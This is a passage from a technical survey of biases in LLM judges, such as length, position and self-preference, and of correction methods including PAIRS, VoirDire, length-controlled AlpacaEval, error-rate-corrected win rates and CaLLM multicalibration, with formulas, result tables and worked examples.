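PAIRS sorts the texts by repeatedly merging two ranked lists. At each step, the judge compares the top remaining text from each list, and the better one goes next in the merged ranking. This assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Because judges sometimes violate this, a second version keeps several possible rankings whenever the judge is unsure. With the researchers' usual setting, this means whenever neither text has a probability above about 71%. It returns the ranking with the highest product of probabilities between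 neighbors:

P(1st beats 2nd) × P(2nd beats 3rd) × …

Sorting saves many comparisons. Mistral 7B used 9,762 comparisons to rank the HANNA stories with the simpler version, while comparing every pair once would take 557,040.

The table gives the rank correlation with human coherence scores, first for direct scoring and then for the second version of PAIRS.

| Judge | News Room | SummEval | HANNA |
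|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 → 0.55 | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.12 → 0.17 | 0.25 → 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.32 → 0.42 | 0.22 → 0.38 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.35 → 0.44 |

Comparing texts improved the judges' agreement with people, but it doesn't remove their biases. Liu and colleagues suggest that length bias may be one reason the two small models gained little on HANNA. Averaging over both orders of the texts improved the rankings further, though only slightly for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose probabilities were often close to 0 or 1.

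Comparing answers can make a judge more sensitive to superficial features. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) found that judges did better on MT-Bench when they compared answers, but better on the adversarial pairs in LLMBar when they scored each answer separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added features such as an assertive tone or extra words, which changed pairwise verdicts more often than they changed separate scores. A forced choice can also exaggerate small differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10, but it picked winners when asked to compare them.

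### What agreement between judges shows

Another option is to ask several judges and trust what they agree on. This works best if the judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number is:

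n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

One panel of ten open judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

Calculating these correlations requires trusted labels to identify which verdicts are wrong. Without labels, a user sees only that the judges agree. Even with labels, the reason for the agreement can be unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with each other more than with human labels. Possible reasons included shared training data, a reluctance to give top scores and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not distinguish between them.

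Suppose two judges score the same four answers. The first gives 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the second gives 8, 7, 4 and 3. Both judges may be responding to quality if each answer is worse than the one before, but they are favoring length if the answers are equally good and each is shorter than the one before. We can't tell from the scores alone which is the case.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a general version of this. In their model, each judge's score is:

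score = u × q + v × c

Here q is the answer's quality and c is a superficial feature such as length, both measured relative to their averages. The weights u (on q) and v (on c) differ between judges. The theorem assumes that q and c are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. It also assumes that the judges' weights on q form a unit vector, and that their weights on c form another unit vector perpendicular to it. Under these assumptions, no number of scores is enough to identify the weights on quality.

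With two judges, one possibility is that judge 1 scores only quality and judge 2 scores only length:

judge 1 = q

judge 2 = c

Another is that both respond equally to quality, while judge 1 prefers short answers and judge 2 prefers long ones:

judge 1 = (q − c) / √2

judge 2 = (q + c) / √2

In both cases the two scores are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell the cases apart. But the user's best estimate of quality is judge 1's score alone in the first case and the average of the two scores in the second.

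If quality varied more than length, rather than by the same amount, the scores could reveal two separate patterns, but not which one was quality. *CARE* (2026) tries to separate shared biases from quality using scores alone, which requires additional assumptions about how the judges' scores are related.

### Rewriting the answers

Shin and Sala solve this problem by collecting different data. Their method, VoirDire, changes a superficial feature of each text and has the same judges score both versions. If the text's quality stays the same, any consistent difference between the scores comes from that feature.

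Some changes are mechanical, such as putting a text in a markdown quote or swapping two answers. For others, Llama-3.1-8B rewrites the text, for example to make it more concise, and a program checks that the rewrite keeps the numbers and enough of the original words. The standard setting uses 32 pairs of texts for each type of change.

For each pair, let Δ be the list of changes in the judges' scores. The method averages the products of these changes into a matrix G, and uses it to adjust each list of original scores x:

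G = average of Δ × Δᵀ

adjusted x = x − α × Gx / λ

λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, which measures the strongest pattern of change. The setting α controls the damping, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete removal of that strongest pattern). VoirDire then looks for a weighted combination of the judges that still varies between texts but changes little when the superficial feature does. The weights w maximize:

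variance of (w · adjusted x) / (wᵀGw + ρ|w|²)

The setting ρ limits how strongly the method penalizes sensitivity to the rewrites.

Suppose judge 1's score is quality plus twice the length, and judge 2's is quality plus length. Answer X has a quality of 3 and a length of 2, so it gets 7 from judge 1 and 5 from judge 2. Answer Y has a quality of 4 and a length of 0, so it gets 4 from both. X's average score is 6 and Y's is 4, although Y is the better answer.

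Making an answer one unit longer raises judge 1's score by 2 and judge 2's by 1. With α at 1, VoirDire removes this pattern, and the final score is twice judge 2's score minus judge 1's. X then scores 3 and Y scores 4, which are their true qualities.

The example works because the judges respond differently to length. If both scores were quality plus length, the rewrites would raise them equally, and removing that pattern would also remove quality. With one judge, the adjustment only rescales the scores, so VoirDire couldn't separate the two pairs in the first example using one judge's 70%.

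### Results and the role of labels

Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets, with 11 open judges for numerical scores and 20 for choices between two options. The largest judge had 14 billion parameters. For each of seven datasets, the table compares VoirDire with the best of the other methods, which included majority voting, simple averaging and *CARE*.

| Dataset | Measure | Best other method | VoirDire |
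|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (star ratings) | Mean absolute error | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| SummEval (coherence) | Mean absolute error | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| Review-5K (ratings of research papers) | Mean absolute error | 1.957 | 1.862 |
| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Accuracy | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| MT-Bench | Accuracy | 61.3% | 62.4% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Accuracy | 74.7% | 73.9% |

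The largest improvements were a 26.8% reduction in error on Yelp and a 5.3-point gain in accuracy on RewardBench 2. On average, error fell by 7.4% and accuracy rose by 2.2 points. VoirDire came first on every dataset except CivilComments, where *CARE* did better.

These improvements are measured against human or reference labels, so the method did more than make the judges agree. Creating and scoring the rewrites needs no labels, but the researchers set aside a labeled 10% to 15% of each dataset to choose the settings and the types of rewrite. They kept two to six types out of between 12 and 53. The main comparison doesn't include a method that fits the judges' weights directly to the same labels, so it's unclear how much the rewrites add to what the labels alone could achieve.

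The damping wasn't always useful. On SummEval, CivilComments and one other dataset, the α chosen using the labelled sample was 0, so VoirDire left the scores unchanged and used the rewrites only to choose the weights. Adding judges didn't always help either. On Review-5K, VoirDire's error was higher with all 11 judges (1.862) than with two (1.598).

A separate test, which needed no quality labels, measured how far the combined score moved when an answer gained attractive formatting or references. The average change for formatting was 0.51 points with simple averaging, 0.42 with CARE and 0.30 with VoirDire. The combined score was therefore less sensitive to formatting with CARE and VoirDire, but this does not show that it was more accurate.

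### When a rewrite changes the quality

If a rewrite also makes an answer better or worse, VoirDire counts part of the judges' response to quality as bias. In Shin and Sala's simulations, the method got worse at finding the biased pattern as more rewrites changed quality or as those changes grew larger. Collecting more pairs can't fix this, because the error appeared even with exact averages.

One of the paper's examples shows the risk. On Yelp, the judges infer a star rating from a customer's review. In one review, the customer loves the patio and is pleased with the wine list. The concise rewrite calls the patio nice and the wine selection good. It passed the automatic checks, but it sounds less enthusiastic, so a judge could reasonably give it a lower rating.

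In an example from *RATE* (2024), a language model rewrote a favorable film review as a negative one, then rewrote the negative version as favorable. The original complained about a jumble of subplots, which became "a rich tapestry" in the final version. *RATE* compares the two rewritten versions, so both contain the changes the model tends to make when rewriting. This can cancel side effects common to both versions, but not a change in quality that occurs in only one.

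### Pulling judges toward a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and uses the judges' consensus as the target. Ten models answered 500 questions and judged one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, which rise with a win and fall with a loss, as in chess. UDA trains a small neural network to adjust how much each verdict changes the ratings, so that each judge's ratings move closer to the average of all ten. The network takes as input numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the question, which helps it detect self-preference.

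The researchers then tested the network on 100 new questions with human preferences. The average spread between judges' ratings fell by 63.4%, from 194 points to 71, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Each correlation covers only ten models, so these figures are imprecise. The consensus had a correlation of 0.89, so a user who already has all ten judges might do better to average their ratings. UDA is more useful for improving a judge that the user wants to run alone.

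Consensus helps when the judges' biases differ in direction. If one judge overrates a model by 100 points, another underrates it by 100 and a third is right, their average is right. Moving each judge halfway toward the average cuts the total error from 200 points to 100. But if the judges overrate the model by 100, 50 and 0 points, the same step changes the errors to 75, 50 and 25. The judges agree more closely, but their total error is still 150 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, UDA could reinforce it.

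One of their experiments shows that agreement between judges can be misleading. When they removed the features based on the judge's own answer, the spread between judges fell even further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.510, lower than with no correction. Someone who saw only the judges' ratings would have chosen this version over the better one. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. Their methods for choosing how to combine votes needed about 100 labels.

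## Correcting a reported win rate

A developer who compares two models often needs only the win rate, and can accept some wrong verdicts if they don't distort it. Two methods correct the win rate directly without changing any of the judge's verdicts, so the judge's accuracy on individual pairs stays the same.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's win rate is the average probability, over 805 instructions, that the judge prefers a model's answer to one from a fixed baseline model. Its developers did not correct for length at first, because the people who labelled their data also preferred longer answers. But once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, models could raise their win rates by writing more. With GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, telling the same model to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 64.3%, while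 telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the two answers to each instruction had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds that model m wins = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The θ terms are the general strengths of the model and the baseline. In the middle term, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length preference. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ terms describe how each model's performance varies with difficulty.

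Setting d to zero removes the middle term. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the remaining predictions over all instructions:

win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Suppose the strength term is −0.4, φ is 1 and the difficulty term is zero. On an instruction where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.76. The log-odds are then 0.36, which gives the model a 59% chance of winning, compared with 40% at equal length. If a judge penalizes length, as some newer ones do with padding, φ is negative and the correction raises the wordier model's win rate.

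The corrected number can still be read as a win rate, because a model scores 50% against itself and the win rates of two models against each other sum to 100%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

The correction made scores much less sensitive to instructions about length. The table shows the win rate, in percent, before and after the correction for each prompt instruction.

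| Model | Concise answers | No request | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

A win rate fixed at 50% would be even less sensitive, so it matters more whether the ranking of models moved closer to the human ranking. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests a gain in accuracy, though the evidence is not conclusive (p = 0.07).

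Self-preference remains after the length correction. Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 7.7 points below Claude 3 Opus's when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 15.1 points below when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, and 2.0 points below when Mistral Large was the judge. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include other biases as extra terms.

### What later work found

A developer could still raise a model's length-controlled win rate by picking the answer length that scores best. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow length limits had a length-controlled win rate of 23% to 29%, depending on the limit. This variation does not prove that the correction failed, because a limit can also change what the answer contains.

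A cruder trick is to exploit the correction itself. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A plain regression attributed the losses to the short answers and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The published version penalizes large values of φ, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still over three times the uncorrected rate.

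The trick works because the regression has to extrapolate the model's performance to lengths it rarely produces. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the same problem can arise without cheating. The regression needs both long and short answers from every model to separate the effect of length from the model's strength, and AlpacaEval does not check that it has them. Where one kind is missing, the paper suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* later used length control as a baseline.

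### When length is part of quality

The main objection to length control is that a longer answer may deserve to win. Suppose a model's installation guides are longer than the baseline's because they include a step that the baseline leaves out. The model tends to win when its answers are longer, so the regression attributes some of those wins to length. Setting the length difference to zero then removes credit for the extra step.

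*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) supports this objection. It splits what makes an answer win into two factors, desirability and the amount of information. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, while the amount of information does. In the paper's experiments, length affected the win rate mainly through the amount of information. Its alternative, AdapAlpaca, has the judge compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so no regression is needed to predict the result of that comparison.

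Dubois and colleagues accept that comparing models as if their answers were equally long is a simplifying assumption. They defend it on the grounds that the corrected ranking is closer to the human one. That is a reasonable defence for a general leaderboard, which aims to predict what Chatbot Arena's visitors prefer. It is weaker for an individual model, because a correlation across 38 models can rise even if the correction is unfair to one of them. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena's voters may be swayed by surface features.

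### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Length control needs no human labels, but it corrects only the bias the user specifies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human labels to measure how often the judge is wrong, whatever the reason.

The method needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of a model's true wins that the judge also calls wins, and specificity is the share of its true losses that the judge also calls losses. The human verdict defines what is true. The judge reports a win either when it recognizes a true win or when it mistakes a loss for one:

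observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it reports a win rate of 0.60. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.50. In 1,000 pairs, the model won 500, and the judge recognized 450 of those wins. The judge also counted 150 of the 500 losses as wins, which brought its total to 600. The correction recovers the true total but doesn't identify the 200 pairs the judge got wrong.

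This judge overstates true win rates below 0.75 and understates those above it. At exactly 0.75, the two kinds of mistake cancel.

The denominator, known as Youden's index, measures how well the judge separates wins from losses. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flips a coin or calls every pair a win. When it is 0, no correction can recover the true rate. If the judge can also call ties, the correction needs a table of error rates for all three outcomes, which takes more labels to estimate.

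### The confidence interval

The corrected rate is uncertain because both the test pairs and the human-labelled set are samples. Lee and colleagues combine the two sources:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n test pairs, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The human-labelled set contains m₁ true wins and m₀ true losses. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of θ, and the full method adds a slight adjustment for small samples.

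Suppose the example has 1,000 test pairs and 100 labelled pairs of each kind. The standard error is then 0.052, so the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. Ignoring the judge's errors would give an interval of 0.57 to 0.63, which misses the true rate. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the labelled set, so even an unlimited number of test pairs would only narrow the margin from 10 points to 9.

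The labelled set should not always contain equal numbers of wins and losses. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, ten of each, and use it to estimate how the judge's two error rates compare. They then divide the rest so that roughly:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

With the example's rates, the ratio is 1.15, so a set of 200 should contain about 107 losses and 93 wins. If the observed rate were 0.36, which corresponds to a true rate of 0.10, the set should contain about 151 losses and 49 wins. The result would then depend mainly on how often the judge mistakes a loss for a win. A user can control the split only partly, because no one knows whether a pair is a win or a loss until a person has judged it.

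Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of each model's pairs as the labelled set. The correction reduced the average error in the win rate for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could not separate models that are close in quality.

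The same labels may give a more precise win rate without the judge. If people labelled 200 random test pairs and the user reported only the human win rate, the margin of error in the example would be 7 points instead of 10. For models near a 50% win rate, and assuming the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge is more precise only if both are above about 85%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues assessed this way on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval's data, where the task was easier.

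### Reusing the labels

A labelled set saves more work if the user can apply it to later models. The formula allows this when only the true win rate changes. Prediction-powered inference, the main alternative, adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the labelled set to the judge's observed rate. If the model in the labelled set had a true rate of 0.75, where this judge's mistakes cancel, that average difference would be zero. Prediction-powered inference would then leave the next model's observed rate of 0.60 uncorrected, while the error-rate formula would return the true rate of 0.50.

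The formula fails when the judge's error rates change with the new model. Suppose a second model also has a true win rate of 0.50 but writes in a confident style that makes its bad answers harder to spot. The judge's sensitivity stays at 0.9, but its specificity falls to 0.5.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.5 |
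| Rate the judge reports | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Rate after the first model's correction | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The two models are equally good, but the raw rates put the second one 10 points ahead, and the correction widens the gap to 17. With the same sample sizes as before, the second model's 95% interval would be about 0.57 to 0.76, which excludes the true rate. More test pairs would narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate.

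Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error:

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.17. The worse the judge was on the old model, the more the division magnifies the mismatch.

Shared error rates also can't correct a wrong ranking. Applying the same rates to both models divides the difference between their scores by Youden's index, which doesn't change the sign of the difference as long as the index is positive. The raw scores already rank the models correctly on average if the judge is equally accurate on both, but even a small difference in accuracy can reverse the order. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a new version of a product is truly 2 points better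 but appears 0.25 points worse because the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version.

Lee and colleagues state that they assume constant error rates and warn that length or style could violate this assumption. They suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference but leaves changes in style to future work.

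### Tests on changing models

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether judges' error rates carry over from one version of an AI system to the next. 35 coding agents, including 20 pairs of successive versions, wrote software fixes for 250 real bug reports and feature requests. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) decided whether each fix worked, and automated tests supplied the reference verdict. The study measured a success rate instead of a win rate, but the formula is the same.

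GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's, and the ranges for the other two judges were even wider. On the same task, judges tended to accept more failed fixes from stronger agents. Upgrading an agent can therefore lower the judge's specificity just by making the agent's failures more convincing.

Without correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between two versions were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. The judges' poor specificity explains much of this increase. At GPT-5 mini's median error rates, Youden's index is only about 0.21, so the formula multiplies any mismatch almost fivefold.

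Noise in the estimated error rates could also make a correction increase the error. Li checked this on a set of web agents with expert labels, where reusing error rates raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The same correction usually reduced the error in simulations where the judge's errors depended on the task but not on the agent, so differences between agents contributed to the increase.

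Fiedler found a case where the correction made a wrong ranking look much more certain. Mistral Large, one of two judges, assessed the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with error rates measured only on Qwen widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge recognized 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's.

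The safest remedy is to label outputs from both models, but this gives up most of the labelling work the judge would save. With separate error rates for each model, the interval in Fiedler's biology test ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference with labels for both models' outputs put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. In Li's study, with 80 tasks labelled for both versions, adding the judge's verdicts made the interval only 5% narrower than using the labels alone.

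Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, try to avoid new labels by combining human data with a regression like the one for length control. Their method, ANCHOR, uses human and judge verdicts on older models to learn how each judge responds to quality and to features such as length and formatting. It then estimates a new model's score from judge verdicts alone. On Chatbot Arena data, its scores had the lowest error of the methods compared. ANCHOR assumes that the judge treats the new model's features the same way it treated them in older models, and that the measured features capture everything besides quality that sways the judge. In the worked example, ANCHOR would help only if the measured features included the confident style and some older models had written that way.

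## Correcting verdicts group by group with human labels

Human labels can correct individual verdicts as well as win rates. CaLLM, the method from *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, combines human labels with a numerical description of the two answers being compared, so it can treat two verdicts differently even if the judge is 70% confident in both.

### Bias as a gap within a group

Let f be the judge's confidence that people will prefer the first answer, and let Y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A group g is a set of pairs with something in common, such as a longer first answer. A band I is a range of confidence, such as 60% to 80%. The judge's bias on a group is the largest gap between its confidence and the human preference rate in any band:

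bias(g) = max over I of |average of (Y − f) for pairs in g with f in I|

If the judge's confidence in the first answer averages 70% in one band and people prefer that answer in half of those pairs, the gap is 20 points. Without separate bands, an overstatement at high confidence could cancel an understatement at low confidence.

The researchers group pairs by length and model family by comparing the first answer with the second. This doesn't work for position, because every pair has a first answer. Instead, they put the two models' names in alphabetical order and group the pairs by which of the two models came first in the prompt.

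This definition of bias covers more than systematic preferences. The overconfident judge described earlier favors neither slot, but its confidence is 25 points too high, which counts as a bias in every group that resembles the whole set. CaLLM therefore does both bias calibration and probability calibration at once, which makes it harder to compare with methods that do only bias calibration.

### Correcting the worst group first

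Multicalibration requires the gaps to be small in many groups at once. The basic procedure finds the group with the largest gap, shifts the confidence of its pairs by that amount, and repeats until every gap is below a tolerance. It has to repeat because groups overlap, so correcting one group can change the gap in another.

Suppose the judge gives the first answer 70% on 200 pairs, 50 of each kind below. For simplicity, treat all confidences as one band.

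| First answer | Human preference rate | Judge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, and from the judge's family | 40% | 70% | 45% | 37.5% | 41.25% |
| Longer only | 50% | 70% | 45% | 45% | 48.75% |
| From the judge's family only | 60% | 70% | 70% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Neither | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

People prefer the longer first answers 45% of the time, so that group has a gap of 25 points. The family group has a gap of 20 points. Step 1 lowers the length group by 25 points. This also lowers half of the family group, which shrinks the family group's gap to 7.5 points. Step 2 removes that gap but leaves the length group 3.75 points too low, which step 3 corrects. The remaining gap halves with each step, and the confidences approach 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%.

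The original judge picks the first answer on every pair and is right on 55% of them. The corrected judge switches to the second answer on the 50 pairs in the top row, which raises accuracy to 60%.

The procedure guarantees accurate averages only over the groups it uses. If the human rates in the first three rows had been 30%, 60% and 70%, both groups would have had the same averages as before, so the procedure would have ended with the same confidences, each 10 points off.

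CaLLM uses a program called MCGrad to find groups where the judge's confidence does not match the human labels, so the user does not have to name a bias in advance. A language model first turns each of the two answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other, compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers, and appends the judge's confidence. MCGrad then uses decision trees to search this data for the groups.

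### How much bias can remain

A group such as "the first answer is longer" may not appear directly in the description that MCGrad sees. The paper's main theorem limits the residual bias anyway. It uses a stand-in h, a group that MCGrad can compute from the description:

bias(g) ≤ max over I of [α × τ + P(I) × (λφ + ψχ)] / P(g and I)

P(I) is the share of pairs in the band, and P(g and I) is the share in both the band and the group. The other symbols are:

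- α, the tolerance of the multicalibration, and τ, the scale of random variation for h
- λ, the part of the judge's error that the description does not capture
- φ, the part of the group's membership that the description does not capture
- ψ, the difference between h and the part of the membership that the description does capture
- χ, the part of the judge's error that the description captures but MCGrad's groups cannot express, plus an allowance that grows with α

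Because λφ and ψχ are products, each is small if either factor is small. The description does not have to reveal which pairs are in the group if it captures where the judge goes wrong.

In general, the term λφ cannot be removed. Suppose the description is the same for every pair and the judge always outputs 50%. People prefer the first answer 70% of the time in a group that contains half of the pairs, and 30% of the time in the other half. The human rate over all pairs is then 50%, the same as the judge's, so MCGrad makes no correction. In this example λ is 0.2 and φ is 0.5. Dividing their product by the group's share of the pairs, 0.5, gives 0.2, which is the bias that remains in the group.

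Adding the group itself to the description makes φ and ψ zero, and the limit becomes:

bias(g) ≤ max over I of α × τ / P(g and I)

A second theorem concerns accuracy. If f* is the corrected confidence, then:

gain in accuracy ≥ average of |2f* − 1| on changed verdicts − 2α × (τ₁ + τ₂)

The average is over all pairs, with unchanged verdicts counted as zero. τ₁ and τ₂ are the scales of random variation for the two directions of change. In the worked example, a quarter of the pairs have a changed verdict at 40%, where |2f* − 1| is 0.2. With α at zero, the theorem gives a gain of at least 5 points, which matches the rise from 55% to 60%. Both theorems assume that the corrected confidences already meet the tolerance on the whole population, but a real correction has to estimate the gaps from a sample.

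### The retest of earlier corrections

The researchers compared CaLLM with order averaging, PORTIA, CalibraEval and length control. The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, which output its confidence as a number. The five datasets were RewardBench (3,000 pairs), MT-Bench (709), Chatbot Arena (53,800), PPE (10,200 pairs with user votes) and PKU (73,900 pairs on safety-related prompts, labelled for helpfulness). The researchers tested each method by five-fold cross-validation, each time fitting it on four-fifths of the data and testing it on the rest. They kept all pairs for the same prompt in the same fold.

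CaLLM learned from about 570 human labels on MT-Bench and about 59,000 on PKU. Order averaging and PORTIA used none. CalibraEval and length control don't need human verdicts to make their corrections, but the researchers used some to choose each method's settings.

To measure the error in a group, they sorted its pairs by confidence and kept a running total of Y − f. The error is the highest value of that total minus the lowest, divided by the number of pairs. If a judge's probability for the first answer is 10 percentage points too high on every pair, its error is 10%.

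The table gives the median reduction in error across the datasets, calculated from the full results. Family covers only four datasets, because both answers in each PKU pair come from the same model. The table also includes temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by one number fitted to the human labels.

| Method | Position | Length | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order averaging | 36% | 17% | 27% |
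| PORTIA | 17% | 22% | 31% |
| CalibraEval | 31% | 15% | 12% |
| Length control | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| Temperature scaling | 55% | 12% | 37% |
| CaLLM | 64% | 60% | 46% |

CaLLM did best on all three, but the temperature scaling results affect how to interpret the position and family figures. Temperature scaling has no information about slots or models and can only make the judge more or less confident overall, yet it reduced the position error more than order averaging did. Much of the measured position bias therefore seems to be overconfidence. The uncorrected judge's errors on Chatbot Arena also suggest overconfidence. They were 16.1% for position, 16.2% for length and 16.1% for family, and three separate biases would be unlikely to match so closely.

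For length, however, CaLLM cut the error by 60%, compared with 12% for temperature scaling, so it must have detected something specific to the answers. On PKU, it cut the length error from 22.5% to 5.6%, while the best earlier method only reduced it to 19.3%.

CaLLM lost three of the 14 comparisons with the earlier methods, all on the two smallest datasets. On RewardBench, order averaging and PORTIA had lower position errors than CaLLM (6.1% and 6.2%, compared with 6.9%), and length control had the lowest family error. On MT-Bench, order averaging had the lowest family error.

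A position error of 13.4% also remained on MT-Bench, down only slightly from 15.9%. With about 140 test pairs per fold, one standard error is about 6 points. The range of a random running total averages about 1.6 standard errors, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an error of around 10%. Neither the original 15.9% nor the remaining 13.4% is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration. On PKU and Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the length errors that remain after CaLLM are small but too large to be chance.

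When the researchers named the groups by adding position, length and family to the description, errors fell where expected from the theory. The length error fell from 5.6% to 2.8% on PKU and from 7.5% to 4.0% on PPE. The position error on RewardBench fell to 4.7%, lower than that of either method that had beaten CaLLM. Family errors barely changed, probably because the judge's own family could already be identified from the embeddings about 98% of the time.

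CaLLM also reduced errors in groups that nobody had named. Among 1,000 groups built from the embeddings of the prompts and answers, CaLLM cut the largest error by a median of 52%, compared with 25% for order averaging. On MT-Bench, the two methods were practically equal.

### Accuracy with and without labels

A fairer comparison is with methods that use the same human labels. One is Platt scaling, which adds a constant shift to temperature scaling. Two others, grouped logistic regression and grouped binning, also correct the confidence group by group, but they form the groups by clustering similar pairs.

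| Method | PKU | Chatbot Arena | PPE | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 63% | 63% | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Order averaging | 64% | 65% | 65% | 88% | 80% |
| CalibraEval | 64% | 65% | 65% | 88% | 81% |
| PORTIA | 61% | 65% | 66% | 87% | 77% |
| Temperature or Platt scaling | 64% | 65% | 65% | 88% | 80% |
| Grouped logistic regression | 64% | 65% | 65% | 88% | 81% |
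| Grouped binning | 64% | 64% | 65% | 88% | 81% |
| CaLLM | 69% | 68% | 67% | 93% | 81% |

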